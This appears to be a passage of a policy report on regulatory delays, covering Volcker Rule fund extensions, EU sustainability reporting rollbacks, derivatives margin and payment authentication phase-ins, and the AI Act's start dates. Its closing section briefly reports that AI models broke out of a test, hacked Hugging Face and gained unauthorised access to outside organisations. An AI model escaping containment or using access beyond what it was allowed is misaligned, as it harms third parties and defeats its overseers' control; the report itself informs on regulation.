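A bank's decision to sell depends on how likely it thinks an extension is. Suppose it can sell a stake today for 90. If it waits and gets an extension, it can hold the stake until the fund ends and receive 100. If it waits and the Fed refuses, it must sell quickly for 75, because buyers know it has no choice. Let *q* be the bank's estimate of the chance of an extension. Waiting is worth 75 + 25 × *q* on average, so the bank should wait if *q* is above 60%.

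For ordinary fund stakes, *q* was close to zero after the last general extension, because only Congress could grant more time. For illiquid funds it was much higher, since the act let the Fed grant another five years and banks had good reason to expect that it would. Goldman's change of forecast is consistent with the bank having become more hopeful of an extension, but also with its having sold the easiest stakes first and been left with those that were hardest to sell.

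SIFMA argued that Congress had meant to let banks leave illiquid funds without disrupting markets. Dennis Kelleher, head of the advocacy group Better Markets, called it "laughable" that such sophisticated firms said year after year that they couldn't sell. Outsiders had trouble judging who was right, because banks disclosed little about what the funds owned. The Fed therefore asked the banks for details of each investment and of their efforts to sell it.

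In December 2016 the Fed published its terms for extensions, which Ropes & Gray's *Volcker Rule* (2016) summarises. The Fed expected to approve most requests if a bank had made meaningful progress in selling its illiquid funds, ran an adequate compliance programme and had not tried to evade the rule. The bank had to list every fund and explain when and how it would leave. A senior legal or compliance officer had to certify that each fund was illiquid. The extension would end when the fund did or in July 2022, whichever came first.

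The progress condition gave banks some reason to keep selling, because a bank that had sold nothing risked a refusal. The terms were otherwise lenient. Some fund contracts let an investor leave if regulation requires it, but the Fed did not require banks to use such clauses or to ask a fund's managers or other investors to release them.

*Volcker fatigue* cites the repeated extensions, the rule's loopholes and the bills to weaken or repeal it as signs that officials were not committed to the rule. That seems too harsh a judgment on the trading ban, which started in July 2015 after one extension. It is a fairer description of how regulators treated the old fund stakes.

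### Looser rules after 2018

Once banks had complied, Congress and the agencies began to narrow the rule. In 2018 Congress exempted community banks and other small banking organisations (Sidley, *Volcker Rule Changes Proposed by US Federal Agencies*, 2018). The agencies then proposed to sort the remaining banks into three groups by how much they traded. Under the proposal, the agencies would presume that a bank with less than $1 billion of trading assets and liabilities complied with the rule (ABA Banking Journal, *Agencies Issue Volcker Rule Overhaul Proposal*, 2018).

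One part of that proposal, a new accounting test for identifying proprietary trades, might have made the rule stricter by accident. Banks complained that the test could cover the easily sold assets they hold for emergencies, according to *Regulators rethink Volcker overhaul to solve accounting glitch*. The agencies left the test out of their final version in 2019. That version kept the most demanding compliance duties only for banks with more than $20 billion of trading assets, according to GlobalCapital's *Volcker rule undergoes slimming regime*.

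The agencies turned to the fund limits in January 2020, with a proposal covered in ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Propose Regulatory Reforms to Volcker Rule's 'Covered Funds' Provisions* (2020). The final rule, which took effect that October, let banks invest more freely in several kinds of fund, including venture capital funds and credit funds, which make loans. Goldman had asked for an exclusion for credit funds in February 2012, and the agencies granted such an exclusion eight years later, long after the general compliance date.

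The main ban on proprietary trading remains in force, but regulators are still easing limits on bank investments in funds. On December 2, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, confirmed that these banks may take non-controlling stakes in venture capital funds. It also withdrew its 2021 guidance on the subject, according to Newsroom America.

The 2020 change benefited some banks that had waited. From October 2020, a bank with an extension until 2022 for an old venture capital fund no longer had to give up its stake if the fund met the new conditions. A bank that had sold a similar stake at a discount to meet the 2017 deadline had taken a loss that turned out to be unnecessary.

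## European sustainability reporting: a "stop the clock" law, then a narrower rule

Banks that sold their fund stakes on time sometimes took losses they could have avoided by waiting. Many European companies had a similar experience with sustainability reports. In April 2025 the EU postponed reporting for companies that had not yet started. In February 2026 it narrowed the rule, exempting about 90% of the companies originally covered, including some that had already published a report.

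### Two directives, introduced in stages

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), which the EU adopted in December 2022, makes companies publish a yearly statement on environmental, social and governance matters. A food producer might report how much water it takes from local rivers and how a drought would affect its business. Companies follow common standards, and an independent firm checks the statement, as White & Case's *Simplified, not abandoned* explains.

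Lawmakers brought companies into the CSRD in three waves. The table gives the first financial year each wave has to report on. Companies publish the report the following year.

| Wave | Original law | After April 2025 | After February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Large listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees | 2024 | 2024 | 2024, but those below new size limits drop out from 2027 |
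| 2: Other large companies | 2025 | 2027 | 2027, and only for those above the new size limits |
| 3: Small and medium-sized listed companies, and some small financial firms | 2026 | 2028 | Exempt |

The original definition of a large company was broad. According to the law firm Eubelius, a company qualified if it met two of three criteria: a balance sheet of €25 million, turnover of €50 million and 250 employees.

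The related Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) requires companies to act as well as disclose. They must look for harm to people and the environment in their own operations and those of their subsidiaries and business partners, then try to prevent or end it. For example, a clothing company might have to deal with child labour at a supplier. EU lawmakers finalised the CSDDD in May 2024 after two years of negotiation, according to Clifford Chance (2026), and the first companies were due to comply in July 2027. The European Commission proposed rewriting it only nine months after lawmakers finished it.

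### Why the pause came first

On February 26, 2025, the Commission proposed a short law that changed only the dates and a longer one, Omnibus I, that changed the duties. Second-wave companies were already two months into the year they had to report on. Their reports were due in 2026, but Omnibus I didn't enter into force until March 18 of that year. Without a separate pause, many of these companies would have been finishing their first report just as the EU released them from the duty.

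The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/794* (2025), the stop-the-clock law, postponed reporting for the second and third waves of companies by two years to spare them "unnecessary and avoidable costs". It also gave the first companies under the CSDDD another year, until July 2028, to prepare and to use guidelines that the Commission had yet to write.

Parliament approved the law on April 3 and the Council on April 14, 47 days after the proposal. National Law Review's *EU Sustainability Omnibus* (2025) called the speed a record. Lawmakers skipped the eight weeks national parliaments normally get to examine a draft and adopted the Commission's text unchanged, according to De Brauw's *Omnibus Stop-the-Clock amendments to CSRD and CSDDD now final* (2025). It probably helped that they didn't yet have to agree on which companies the final rule would cover.

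The EU paused its sustainability reporting rule before narrowing it, an approach it has also drawn on in its Digital Omnibus on AI. Pausing first changes the negotiations that follow. Without the pause, second-wave companies would have had to publish full reports in 2026 if the talks on Omnibus I had stalled, so lawmakers who liked the original rule could have gained by stalling. With the pause, those companies would have had nothing to publish until 2028 even if the talks had stalled. Opponents still needed a deal to stop the original rule from returning, but they had much longer to get one.

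The pause did not cover first-wave companies. In July 2025 the Commission separately relaxed some of their disclosure requirements. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission adopts "quick fix" for companies already conducting corporate sustainability reporting* describes this as a necessary fix for companies the pause had left out.

### What Omnibus I removed

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) limits the CSRD to companies with both more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million of turnover. A company with 3,000 employees and turnover of €300 million is therefore exempt.

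The law firm Ropes & Gray estimated that the new limits would take 90% of companies out of the CSRD and 70% out of the CSDDD, according to ESG Dive. The directive itself gives no figure. ESG Today's *EU States Give Final Approval to Omnibus Package to Cut Sustainability Reporting* reported that the final deal went much further than the Commission's proposal. A company that expected in early 2025 to remain covered could therefore be exempt by the end of the year.

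For the CSDDD, the size thresholds rose from 1,000 employees and €450 million of turnover to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. All remaining companies must comply from July 2029. For the largest of them, the date has moved twice, from 2027 to 2028 and then to 2029. Lawmakers also dropped the requirement to adopt a climate transition plan and removed the EU-wide liability rules, so when victims can sue will depend on national law. National authorities can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

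Companies that still have to report under the CSRD will report less. In July 2026 the Commission revised the reporting standards, cutting the number of mandatory items by more than 60%. It expects this to lower reporting costs by more than 30% per company, according to the announcement reproduced by Sustainability Reports. The new standards have since become law, according to XBRL International's *Revised ESRS become law*. The reports' usefulness need not fall by as much as the number of items, because the Commission was supposed to remove the least important ones. But a second-wave company that reports on 2027 will be complying two years late with a weaker rule.

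The exemptions could be reversed. The Commission must report by April 2031 on whether to extend the CSRD again to large companies below the new limits, and by July 2031 on whether to return the CSDDD to its old limits. Any extension would need new legislation.

### Who shaped the proposal

The Commission invited selected organisations to closed meetings on Omnibus I, including a roundtable on February 6, 2025, but did not hold a public consultation. For their report *By invitation only*, written for the campaign group Transparency International EU, Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) obtained the list of participants 17 months later through an access-to-documents request. At least two-thirds of the 110 organisations represented business, and 13 described themselves as non-governmental organisations (NGOs).

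Although the Commission cited the burdens on small companies to justify the reform, these companies had little contact with the main officials either. Kergueno and colleagues counted the published meetings of Valdis Dombrovskis (the commissioner in charge of simplification), his staff, and Jörgen Warborn, who led Parliament's work on Omnibus I. Small and medium-sized companies and their representatives accounted for less than 4% of these meetings.

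ExxonMobil met Dombrovskis the day before the roundtable and later said the CSDDD had been "modified because of our advocacy". But companies have reason to exaggerate their influence to shareholders, and, as with the Volcker Rule, lobbying records are more reliable evidence of access than of effect. The Commission also had a broader argument for the reform, because Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness had called the sustainability rules a major source of regulatory burden.

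According to 3E, eight NGOs complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that the Commission had rushed the changes undemocratically. Their complaint concerned only the CSDDD changes. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, examined it together with complaints about proposals on farming and migrant smuggling. Her *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025), published that November, found that the shortcomings across the three cases together amounted to maladministration.

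The Commission's own rules normally require an impact assessment and a public consultation for a proposal this important. It skipped both because it considered the matter urgent. Anjinho accepted that the Commission can skip these steps in an emergency, but found that it had interpreted urgency so broadly that its leaders could apply the term to almost anything. It had also failed to seek a balanced range of views and had given its own departments less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment on the draft, although its fast-track procedure allows 48.

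The Commission replied that its rules are not legally binding and that it had consulted widely in other ways. According to European Ombudsman records, it said it had to act before the next waves of reporting began in 2026 and 2027. It also wanted to postpone and simplify the reporting rules together because it thought separate proposals would prolong uncertainty for companies.

The approaching dates were a good reason to rush the pause, since second-wave companies were spending money every month, but a weaker reason to rush the substantive changes. Once the pause was in force, the next companies had until 2027, and lawmakers negotiated for almost eight more months. The Commission could have used some of that time for an impact assessment, although a long one would have left companies less time to prepare for the new rule.

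Parliament and the Council still reached their deal two weeks after Anjinho's findings. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) closed the case that June. The Commission had promised to record and explain future exceptions, but Anjinho thought its plans still lacked concrete steps.

### What companies did after the clock stopped

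The best evidence on companies' plans comes from surveys by firms that sell reporting software, audits or advice. These firms benefit if companies keep reporting, and companies that take sustainability seriously may be more likely to respond.

Two surveys date from around the time lawmakers were considering the pause. Coolset, a software company, surveyed more than 250 mid-sized and larger companies for *EU Omnibus proposal* (2025) and found that most planned to continue reporting. KPMG (2025) asked its own audit and advisory teams about their clients' projects. The teams reported that 12% of projects had stopped, 22% were on hold and 8% were undecided. If these are all shares of the same total, 58% were going ahead. KPMG also found that some companies carried on because they expected to remain covered or because investors wanted the information, while others worried that a country might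 not write the pause into its law in time.

After the pause, PwC's *Global Sustainability Reporting Survey 2025* covered 496 companies that reported, or planned to report, under the CSRD or an international alternative. Of those planning to report under the CSRD, about 40% said they would take the full two-year postponement, and another 40% said they would keep to the original timeline. But some of the second group planned to use a different reporting framework, so fewer than 40% may have been preparing the report the CSRD originally required.

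The software company osapiens surveyed 403 finance, technology and sustainability executives in December 2025 and January 2026. ESG Today's *90% of Companies No Longer in CSRD Scope Plan to Maintain, Expand* reports that about 90% of the companies that Omnibus I had removed from the CSRD planned to maintain or expand their reporting. PwC's result sounds much less positive, but its answers are easier to interpret because PwC asked about a specific date, while "maintaining" reporting could mean publishing a few pages on emissions. Neither survey shows what companies eventually published.

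The evidence on first-wave companies is better. The accounting firm EY (2026) reviewed 196 sustainability statements for 2025, mostly from first-wave companies, and found clearer explanations and better data than a year earlier. The sample includes only companies that published a statement, so it can't show how many stopped reporting. Most of these companies also had little choice about reporting, because the pause did not apply to them. They had already built their systems for the 2024 report, so another report would have cost them less than a first report would have cost a second-wave company.

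Some first-wave companies had no legal duty to report, because an EU directive binds companies only after their country writes it into national law. Reporting for 2025 was mandatory in 22 of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Several of the other governments were still waiting for the outcome of Omnibus I. EY (2026) notes that many companies reported voluntarily, whether or not their country had adopted the law, but it doesn't separate companies that wanted to report from those that had already done most of the work when they learned they were exempt.

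Governments that adopted the CSRD late spared some of their companies the cost of reporting. A listed company with 700 employees had to report on 2024 only if its country had adopted the directive on time, and Omnibus I exempts it from 2027 in either case. Lawmakers reduced this unfairness by letting countries exempt such companies for 2025 and 2026 as well. Sweden may use this option, as Colliander (2026), in *Färre bolag måste hållbarhetsrapportera*, reported in October that the government's draft law could exempt companies from reporting on that year. The government had also raised the turnover limit from an earlier draft to 5 billion kronor, as the country's main business lobby had demanded.

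### The penalty for preparing early

In the simple model of preparation above, preparing early costs 10 and preparing in a rush costs 16. Suppose that when the Commission announces the pause, one second-wave company has finished preparing and spent 10, another has spent 6, and a third has spent nothing. If Omnibus I then exempts all three, the company that prepared fully as the law required loses the most, while the one that did nothing to comply loses nothing.

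The company that has spent 6 can't recover that money, so its decision whether to finish depends only on future costs. Finishing now costs 4. If it stops and later turns out to be covered, finishing will cost 6, because it will have to hire new staff and update its data. Let *s* be the chance that it stays covered. Stopping costs 6 × *s* on average, so the company should finish only if *s* is above 67%. KPMG's finding that a fifth of projects were on pause fits this calculation, since a company can pause until it learns more about *s*.

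Preparing early can put a company at a disadvantage even if the rule still covers it. If the lighter standards cut the cost of preparing by 30%, as the Commission expects for reporting costs, a company that waited will pay 7 instead of 10. The pause also gave it two more years, so it avoids the rush that would have cost it 16.

Early work still has some value if companies use the data for other purposes. A company might learn that its suppliers waste energy, or it might give the same figures to a bank that asks for them. PwC cites continuing demand for this data from investors, customers and some authorities, including some US states. But the benefit varies a lot, and a company that prepared only because the law required it will have little reason to start early for the next deadline.

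### Did the pause save money or remove supporters?

If the EU was going to narrow the CSRD anyway, the pause prevented waste. Without it, thousands of second-wave companies would have built systems, paid for an outside check and published a report in 2026, then learned that they didn't need to publish another. Investors would have gained one year of data from them, but it would have had limited use without later years for comparison.

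In April 2025, however, lawmakers had not yet agreed to narrow the rule. When they called the costs "unnecessary", they were assuming they would reach an agreement. If the negotiations had failed, companies that had stopped work would have had to restart it, and the public would have lost two years of reports for no lasting benefit.

The pause may also have weakened support for the original rule. Without the pause, most second-wave companies would have paid for their first report by December 2025, when negotiators settled the final limits. They would then have gained less from an exemption, and some might have wanted competitors to bear the same costs. The SEC's postponements for small companies may have similarly weakened support for the American auditor's check.

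The first wave provides some evidence against this. Many of its companies had already published a report, but lawmakers still exempted the smaller ones and let countries apply the exemption early. Having paid the first-year costs evidently didn't give these companies enough reason or influence to keep the rule in place. Companies that report voluntarily may not defend a legal duty either, because without one they can choose what to disclose and stop whenever they like. The surveys covered whether companies would keep reporting, not whether they wanted the law to require it.

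The Commission also proposed the pause and the narrower rule on the same day, so the pause can't have prompted the proposal to narrow the rule. The SEC's postponements, by contrast, began six years before Congress granted the permanent exemption. The European pause more likely affected how far lawmakers narrowed the rule, because it removed a deadline that would have helped defenders of the original. The final limits were much looser than the Commission's proposal, which fits this explanation, but strong business lobbying and a general push for deregulation could have produced the same result without a pause.

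## Derivatives margin and online payment checks: delays that ended in compliance

The EU narrowed its sustainability rules within a year of pausing them. Two other delayed rules, one on collateral for derivatives and one on identity checks for online payments, kept nearly all of their content. Both now apply, although the last firms started one to three years late.

### Collateral against a failed trading partner

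Many standard derivatives go through a clearing house, which stands between the two sides and collects collateral, or margin, from both. Without one, each side has to trust the other to pay. In September 2013 the Basel Committee and IOSCO, an international body of securities regulators, agreed that firms with large portfolios of uncleared derivatives must exchange margin on them too.

Suppose a bank and a hedge fund agree an interest-rate swap, rates move, and the swap becomes worth €2 million to the bank. The fund hands over €2 million of "variation margin", which is what the bank would otherwise lose if the fund failed that day. But after a failure the bank might need ten days to arrange a replacement, and the price could move further against it in that time. The fund therefore also posts "initial margin", set at €3 million if that would cover the move in 99 out of 100 ten-day periods.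 The bank posts initial margin too, because the fund faces the same risk, so both sides lock up assets for as long as the swap lasts.

Regulators phased in initial margin by size, starting with the largest firms. They measured size by the total notional amount of contracts across each company group. Notional amount is the face value used to calculate a contract's payments. The thresholds and actual dates below come from ISDA (2026), the trade association for derivatives firms. The 2013 dates follow from a report on the legal news site JD Supra that regulators delayed the whole schedule by nine months in March 2015.

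| Group's uncleared derivatives | Date under the 2013 schedule | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Above €3 trillion | December 2015 | September 2016 (February 2017 in the EU) |
| Above €2.25 trillion | December 2016 | September 2017 |
| Above €1.5 trillion | December 2017 | September 2018 |
| Above €0.75 trillion | December 2018 | September 2019 |
| Above €50 billion | December 2019 | September 2021 |
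| Above €8 billion | December 2019 | September 2022 |

The rule also exempts trades that a firm made before its own start date, and this exemption shrinks as those contracts expire.

### Splitting the last phase

The first three phases brought in only 34 firms, by ISDA's count. The last phase would have cut the threshold from €750 billion to €8 billion in a single step. The American Bankers Association warned about the logistics of adding so many firms at once, according to ABA Banking Journal.

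Many of the new firms might never have to exchange any initial margin. Two groups can leave up to €50 million of it unexchanged, so they exchange €20 million if the calculation gives €70 million, and nothing if it gives €30 million. Christopher Giancarlo, a former chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, worried that small firms would pay for systems and paperwork they might not need, according to Mondaq's *BCBS and IOSCO Extend Initial Margin Implementation Periods*.

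In July 2019 the Basel Committee and IOSCO split the phase in two. Firms above €50 billion kept the September 2020 date, while smaller firms got until September 2021. The two bodies also promised to keep monitoring progress (Basel Committee and IOSCO, *Margin requirements for non-centrally cleared derivatives*, 2019). Nine months later they postponed both dates by a year so that firms had enough staff to deal with the pandemic (Basel Committee and IOSCO, *Margin requirements for non-centrally cleared derivatives*, 2020).

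National law changed more slowly than the international schedule. The CFTC's *Margin Requirements for Uncleared Swaps for Swap Dealers and Major Swap Participants* (2020) records that the agency adopted the 2019 extension only in April 2020, the same month the international bodies postponed again. Until then, the international schedule gave small American firms more time, but the US rule still required them to start in September 2020. They could slow down if they trusted that the extension would be adopted, but they had to keep preparing to be sure of complying.

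### How much margin firms collect

Each year, ISDA surveys the firms from the first three phases. The table gives the initial margin they held, in billions of dollars. The 2023 breakdown comes from Strongin Dodds (2025).

| End of year | Total | Required by regulation | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 430.9 | 364.1 | 66.7 |
| 2024 | 431.2 | 354.3 | 76.8 |
| 2025 | 524.7 | 428.8 | 95.9 |

At the end of 2025, the required amount was slightly more than the $423.5 billion that all market participants had to post at major clearing houses for interest-rate and credit derivatives, so the rule is working on a large scale.

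These figures are weaker evidence of how the phase-in affected the total. All six phases had begun by 2022, yet required margin fell by almost 3% in 2024 and then rose by 21% in 2025. The total can also change with trading volumes, market risk and exchange rates, and as new contracts that the rule covers replace old ones.

The survey also can't show whether small firms kept their portfolios below €8 billion to avoid the rule, as some American companies did near the $75 million Sarbanes-Oxley threshold. ISDA doesn't survey firms from the last three phases, although its totals include the margin they exchange with larger firms. Small firms had a reason to stay below the threshold, but it counts only uncleared derivatives, so a firm could get under it by moving trades to a clearing house, where it would have to post margin anyway. Avoiding the rule this way does little harm. It would be more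 worrying if firms stopped hedging their risks.

A firm above the threshold can also use the €50 million allowance. If it would owe €120 million of initial margin to one dealer, it might divide its trades among three dealers and owe each €40 million, which it need not post. Splitting trades has a drawback, because positions that offset each other at one dealer no longer do so when spread across three.

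### Two proofs of identity

The EU's revised Payment Services Directive, known as PSD2, requires strong customer authentication, which means two independent proofs that a customer is who they claim to be. A proof can be something the customer knows, such as a password, something they have, such as a phone, or a physical feature, such as a fingerprint. A thief who has stolen only a card number therefore can't pay with it. For online payments, authentication must also produce a code that is valid only for one amount and one recipient, so a criminal can't reuse it for another purchase.

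The EU published the technical standards in March 2018, and they applied from September 14, 2019. Trade bodies for European banks warned in June 2019 that they needed more time, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EBA publishes Opinion on the elements of strong customer authentication under PSD2* (2019).

Part of their difficulty was coordination. An online card payment involves the bank that issued the card, the merchant and the merchant's payment company. If the merchant's website can't pass on a request for a second proof of identity, the bank must either refuse the payment or break the rule. A bank that prepared early would still depend on merchants that hadn't, and a merchant that added the extra step before its rivals did might lose impatient customers to them.

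The EBA responded that month by letting national authorities delay enforcement for online card payments, though the legal start date didn't change. Firms that wanted the extra time had to agree on a migration plan with their national authority and carry it out quickly. In October 2019 the EBA set December 31, 2020 as the end of the enforcement delay and listed actions for authorities and payment firms to complete by then.

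Firms also had to report their progress using the same set of measures, so that authorities could step in if a firm fell behind. The EBA's *Report on the data provided by payment service providers on their readiness* (2021) gives the results. The figures below are medians across countries.

| | June 2020 | September 2020 | December 2020 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards that support strong authentication | 62% | 64% | 91% | 98% |
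| Online merchants that support it | 70% | 74% | 91% | 96% |
| Online card payments that broke the rule, according to card issuers | 73% | 63% | 60% | 11% |

By the deadline, most cards and merchants had the necessary technology, and the share of cards was within the 90% to 95% that the EBA had expected. Yet 60% of payments in the last quarter of 2020 didn't comply. That share fell to 11% within four months of the deadline. The reporting and migration plans may have helped firms prepare their systems, but most firms seem to have started using those systems properly only when authorities could enforce the rule.

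Firms could comply with the payment rule without adding a second authentication step to most payments. The standards allow exemptions for small amounts and for payments that a firm's own analysis finds to be low-risk, among others. Between late 2020 and April 2021, the median share of payments for which issuers requested strong authentication rose from 16% to 28%, while the share for which they used an exemption rose more, from 6% to 31%.

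The readiness data have weaknesses. The EBA warned that some firms had misreported their exemptions and that some authorities had collected data from only part of the industry. Progress also varied widely between countries, and the average share of payments that broke the rule in April 2021 was 19%, well above the median. Banco de España, Spain's central bank, describes a gradual migration that extended authentication to smaller and smaller payments or used exemptions flexibly.

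### The British extensions

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gave firms longer. It originally planned a phased introduction ending in March 2021, according to the law firm Fieldfisher's *Further delays to SCA*. The FCA added six months because of the pandemic, as Pinsent Masons' *Strong customer authentication deadline reset again* reported. In May 2021 it added another six because the industry still wasn't ready.

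In *Deadline extension for Strong Customer Authentication*, the FCA called March 14, 2022 "the latest we expect" firms to comply in full. But the law firm Linklaters wrote in *Are you authentic?* that enforcement would begin on that date "at the earliest". After several postponements, lawyers had reason to allow for another. The FCA did not extend the deadline again.

The EBA's readiness figures leave out the UK, so they don't show whether the extra 15 months made British firms better prepared. By April 2021, 11 months before the British deadline, about nine in ten online card payments in the typical EU country already complied. That suggests many British firms could also have met an earlier deadline, though they may have started from a different point.

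### Did fraud fall?

Fraud losses reported by card issuers fell from 0.12% of online card spending in June 2020 to 0.06% in April 2021. The EBA said the increase in authentication coincided with this fall and may have caused it. However, half of the fall had happened by December 2020, when most online card payments still broke the rule. Something else probably contributed, unless the few payments that firms were already checking were the ones most exposed to fraud.

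Other data show that fraud was already falling. ECB's *Card fraud in Europe declines significantly* (2023) reports that fraud without a physical card, which includes online fraud, fell by 12% in 2021. But the value of all card fraud had already fallen by 8% in 2020, according to the ECB announcement as republished by the website NoCash. Online checks also can't explain the 42% fall in 2021 in fraud with counterfeit cards at shops and cash machines.

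Another approach is to compare payments with and without strong authentication. In early data on online and other remote card payments, the fraud rate without it was five times as high by number of payments and three times as high by value, according to EBA (2022). EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) found a smaller gap in 2024, when the fraud rate for card payments within the European Economic Area (EEA) was twice as high without authentication as with it.

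These comparisons can mislead because firms don't choose at random which payments to check. For bank transfers, payments with strong authentication had higher fraud rates, probably because banks apply it to larger and riskier transfers. For cards, firms may exempt payments they consider safe, which would make authentication look less effective than it is. But criminals also look for payments that avoid the check. If authentication only moves fraud to unchecked payments, the difference in fraud rates exaggerates how much fraud it prevents.

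Card fraud was also about 17 times as common for payments to recipients outside the EEA, where the law may not require strong authentication, as for domestic payments. The EBA and ECB treat this as evidence that the requirement works. But even payments with strong authentication had much higher fraud rates when the recipient was outside the EEA, so authentication can explain only part of the difference. The EBA and ECB data cover every country only from 2022, after the EU deadline, so they don't allow a full comparison with the years before the rule.

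Authentication probably reduced card fraud, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. Criminals have turned to tricking people into approving payments themselves. Such manipulation made up 74% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier. Total payment fraud rose from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion over the same period, according to EBA (2025). Firms that comply fully with the rule can still lose money to a kind of fraud it wasn't designed to stop.

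### Why neither delay led to repeal

In both cases, regulators postponed the rule without reopening its main requirements. The margin threshold stayed at €8 billion through all three postponements, and the Basel Committee and IOSCO said their 2020 revision made "no other substantive changes" to the framework. The 2015 postponement did make the start slightly easier by phasing in variation margin over six months. The standards for online payments changed later, but the amendment in EBA's *Final Report on the amendment of the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022) applied to customers viewing their account information, not to those paying online.

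The rules survived partly because regulators had dealt with some common objections before the delays began. The margin rules already exempted small portfolios, and the payment standards already had nine exemptions. An industry that complained about inconvenience could use these exemptions and had less need to ask for a new law. This explains more than the rules' fixed content does, since a rule that survives intact has fixed content by definition.

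Regulators' success did not depend on announcing a final date and keeping it. The EBA kept its December 2020 deadline, even during the pandemic, but the 2019 dates for the last margin phases lasted less than a year, and the FCA moved its deadline twice after setting its first timetable. Firms therefore had good reason to doubt the later dates too.

Postponements during the pandemic may have damaged regulators' credibility less than ordinary ones would, because even firm regulators might postpone in a pandemic. In the model of preparation above, one postponement was enough to make a company wait. Suppose the company again starts out 80% confident that its regulator is firm, but that 60% of firm regulators and 90% of yielding ones would postpone in a pandemic. After a postponement, its confidence falls only to 73%, and it gives the next date a 74% chance of holding. Waiting would cost it 11.8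 on average, compared with 10 for preparing, so it keeps preparing.

Measuring progress probably helped bring about compliance with the online payment checks. Once the EBA knew that 91% of cards and merchants in the typical country had the technology, firms could hardly argue that the industry as a whole was unable to start. The evidence that measurement helped with margin is weaker. Regulators said they were monitoring progress, but ISDA's surveys measure the collateral that large firms exchange, not how many small firms were ready for the last two phases.

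Large derivatives firms were already exchanging margin when regulators postponed the last phases. They had built systems and written contracts that smaller firms could copy, and their experience made it hard to call the rule unworkable. Strong authentication wasn't phased in by firm size, so a phase-in can't explain why both rules survived. Starting with the largest firms can even make it easier to exempt the rest, as happened with Sarbanes-Oxley, because most of the money is already covered.

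Both rules also protect the firms that have to follow them. A bank that collects initial margin loses less when a trading partner fails. Payment firms and others bore most card fraud losses in 2024 (customers bore 38%), and a payment firm that uses an exemption is liable if the payment is unauthorised. Firms therefore had reasons to want the finished system even while they asked for more time to build it. Giancarlo and the bank trade groups objected to the timetable and the cost of preparing, not to collecting margin or checking identities.

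## Which AI rules have kept their start dates and which have moved

Governments now postpone AI laws too. The largest delay in the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. But the act's frontier AI obligations began on schedule in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them followed on schedule a year later. California's frontier law also started on time, but New York legislators gave developers more time and weakened the state's law.

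### Two sets of duties in the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, with start dates spread over the following three years. It sets some duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, and others for companies that make or use AI systems for particular high-risk purposes.

Suppose a recruitment company builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of an OpenAI model. OpenAI's duties for the model began in August 2025. The recruitment company's duties for the tool were originally due to begin in August 2026 but now begin in December 2027.

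The table is based on a summary by the law firm Cooley, except for the date for older models, which comes from a Commission announcement that PubAffairs Bruxelles republished as *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain harmful practices | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
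| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties on models already on the market before August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 | Unchanged |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
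| AI safety components in products such as toys and medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties, which are the EU's frontier AI obligations. These generally apply to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations).

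These developers must notify the Commission when they are building such a model, keep it secure, and assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers they must consider, including chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI.

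Models that were on the market before August 2025 have a temporary exemption. A model from June 2025 doesn't have to comply with the rules until August 2027, but one released in September 2025 had to comply immediately. The exemption matters less each year because frontier developers replace their leading models quickly.

### A year of duties without penalties

Between August 2025 and August 2026, the model duties were binding, but the European Commission couldn't fine developers for ignoring them. The Commission says its AI Office, which supervises these developers, used the year to receive information and hold "technical compliance dialogues" with them. Unlike the EBA's enforcement delay for online payment checks, this gap was in the law from the start, so the Commission didn't need to announce an extension.

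Developers could show how they complied by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign. A company that refuses the code still has to comply with the act in some other way.

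The Commission says that most of the relevant developers signed the code and are implementing it. That is some evidence of early compliance, but it comes from the body responsible for making the law work and largely concerns what companies told the AI Office. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, The Future Society and two other groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself.

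Two security failures raised more specific doubts. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had signed the code. Their precautions failed in these cases, but that does not show that either company broke the law.

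### What enforcement has followed

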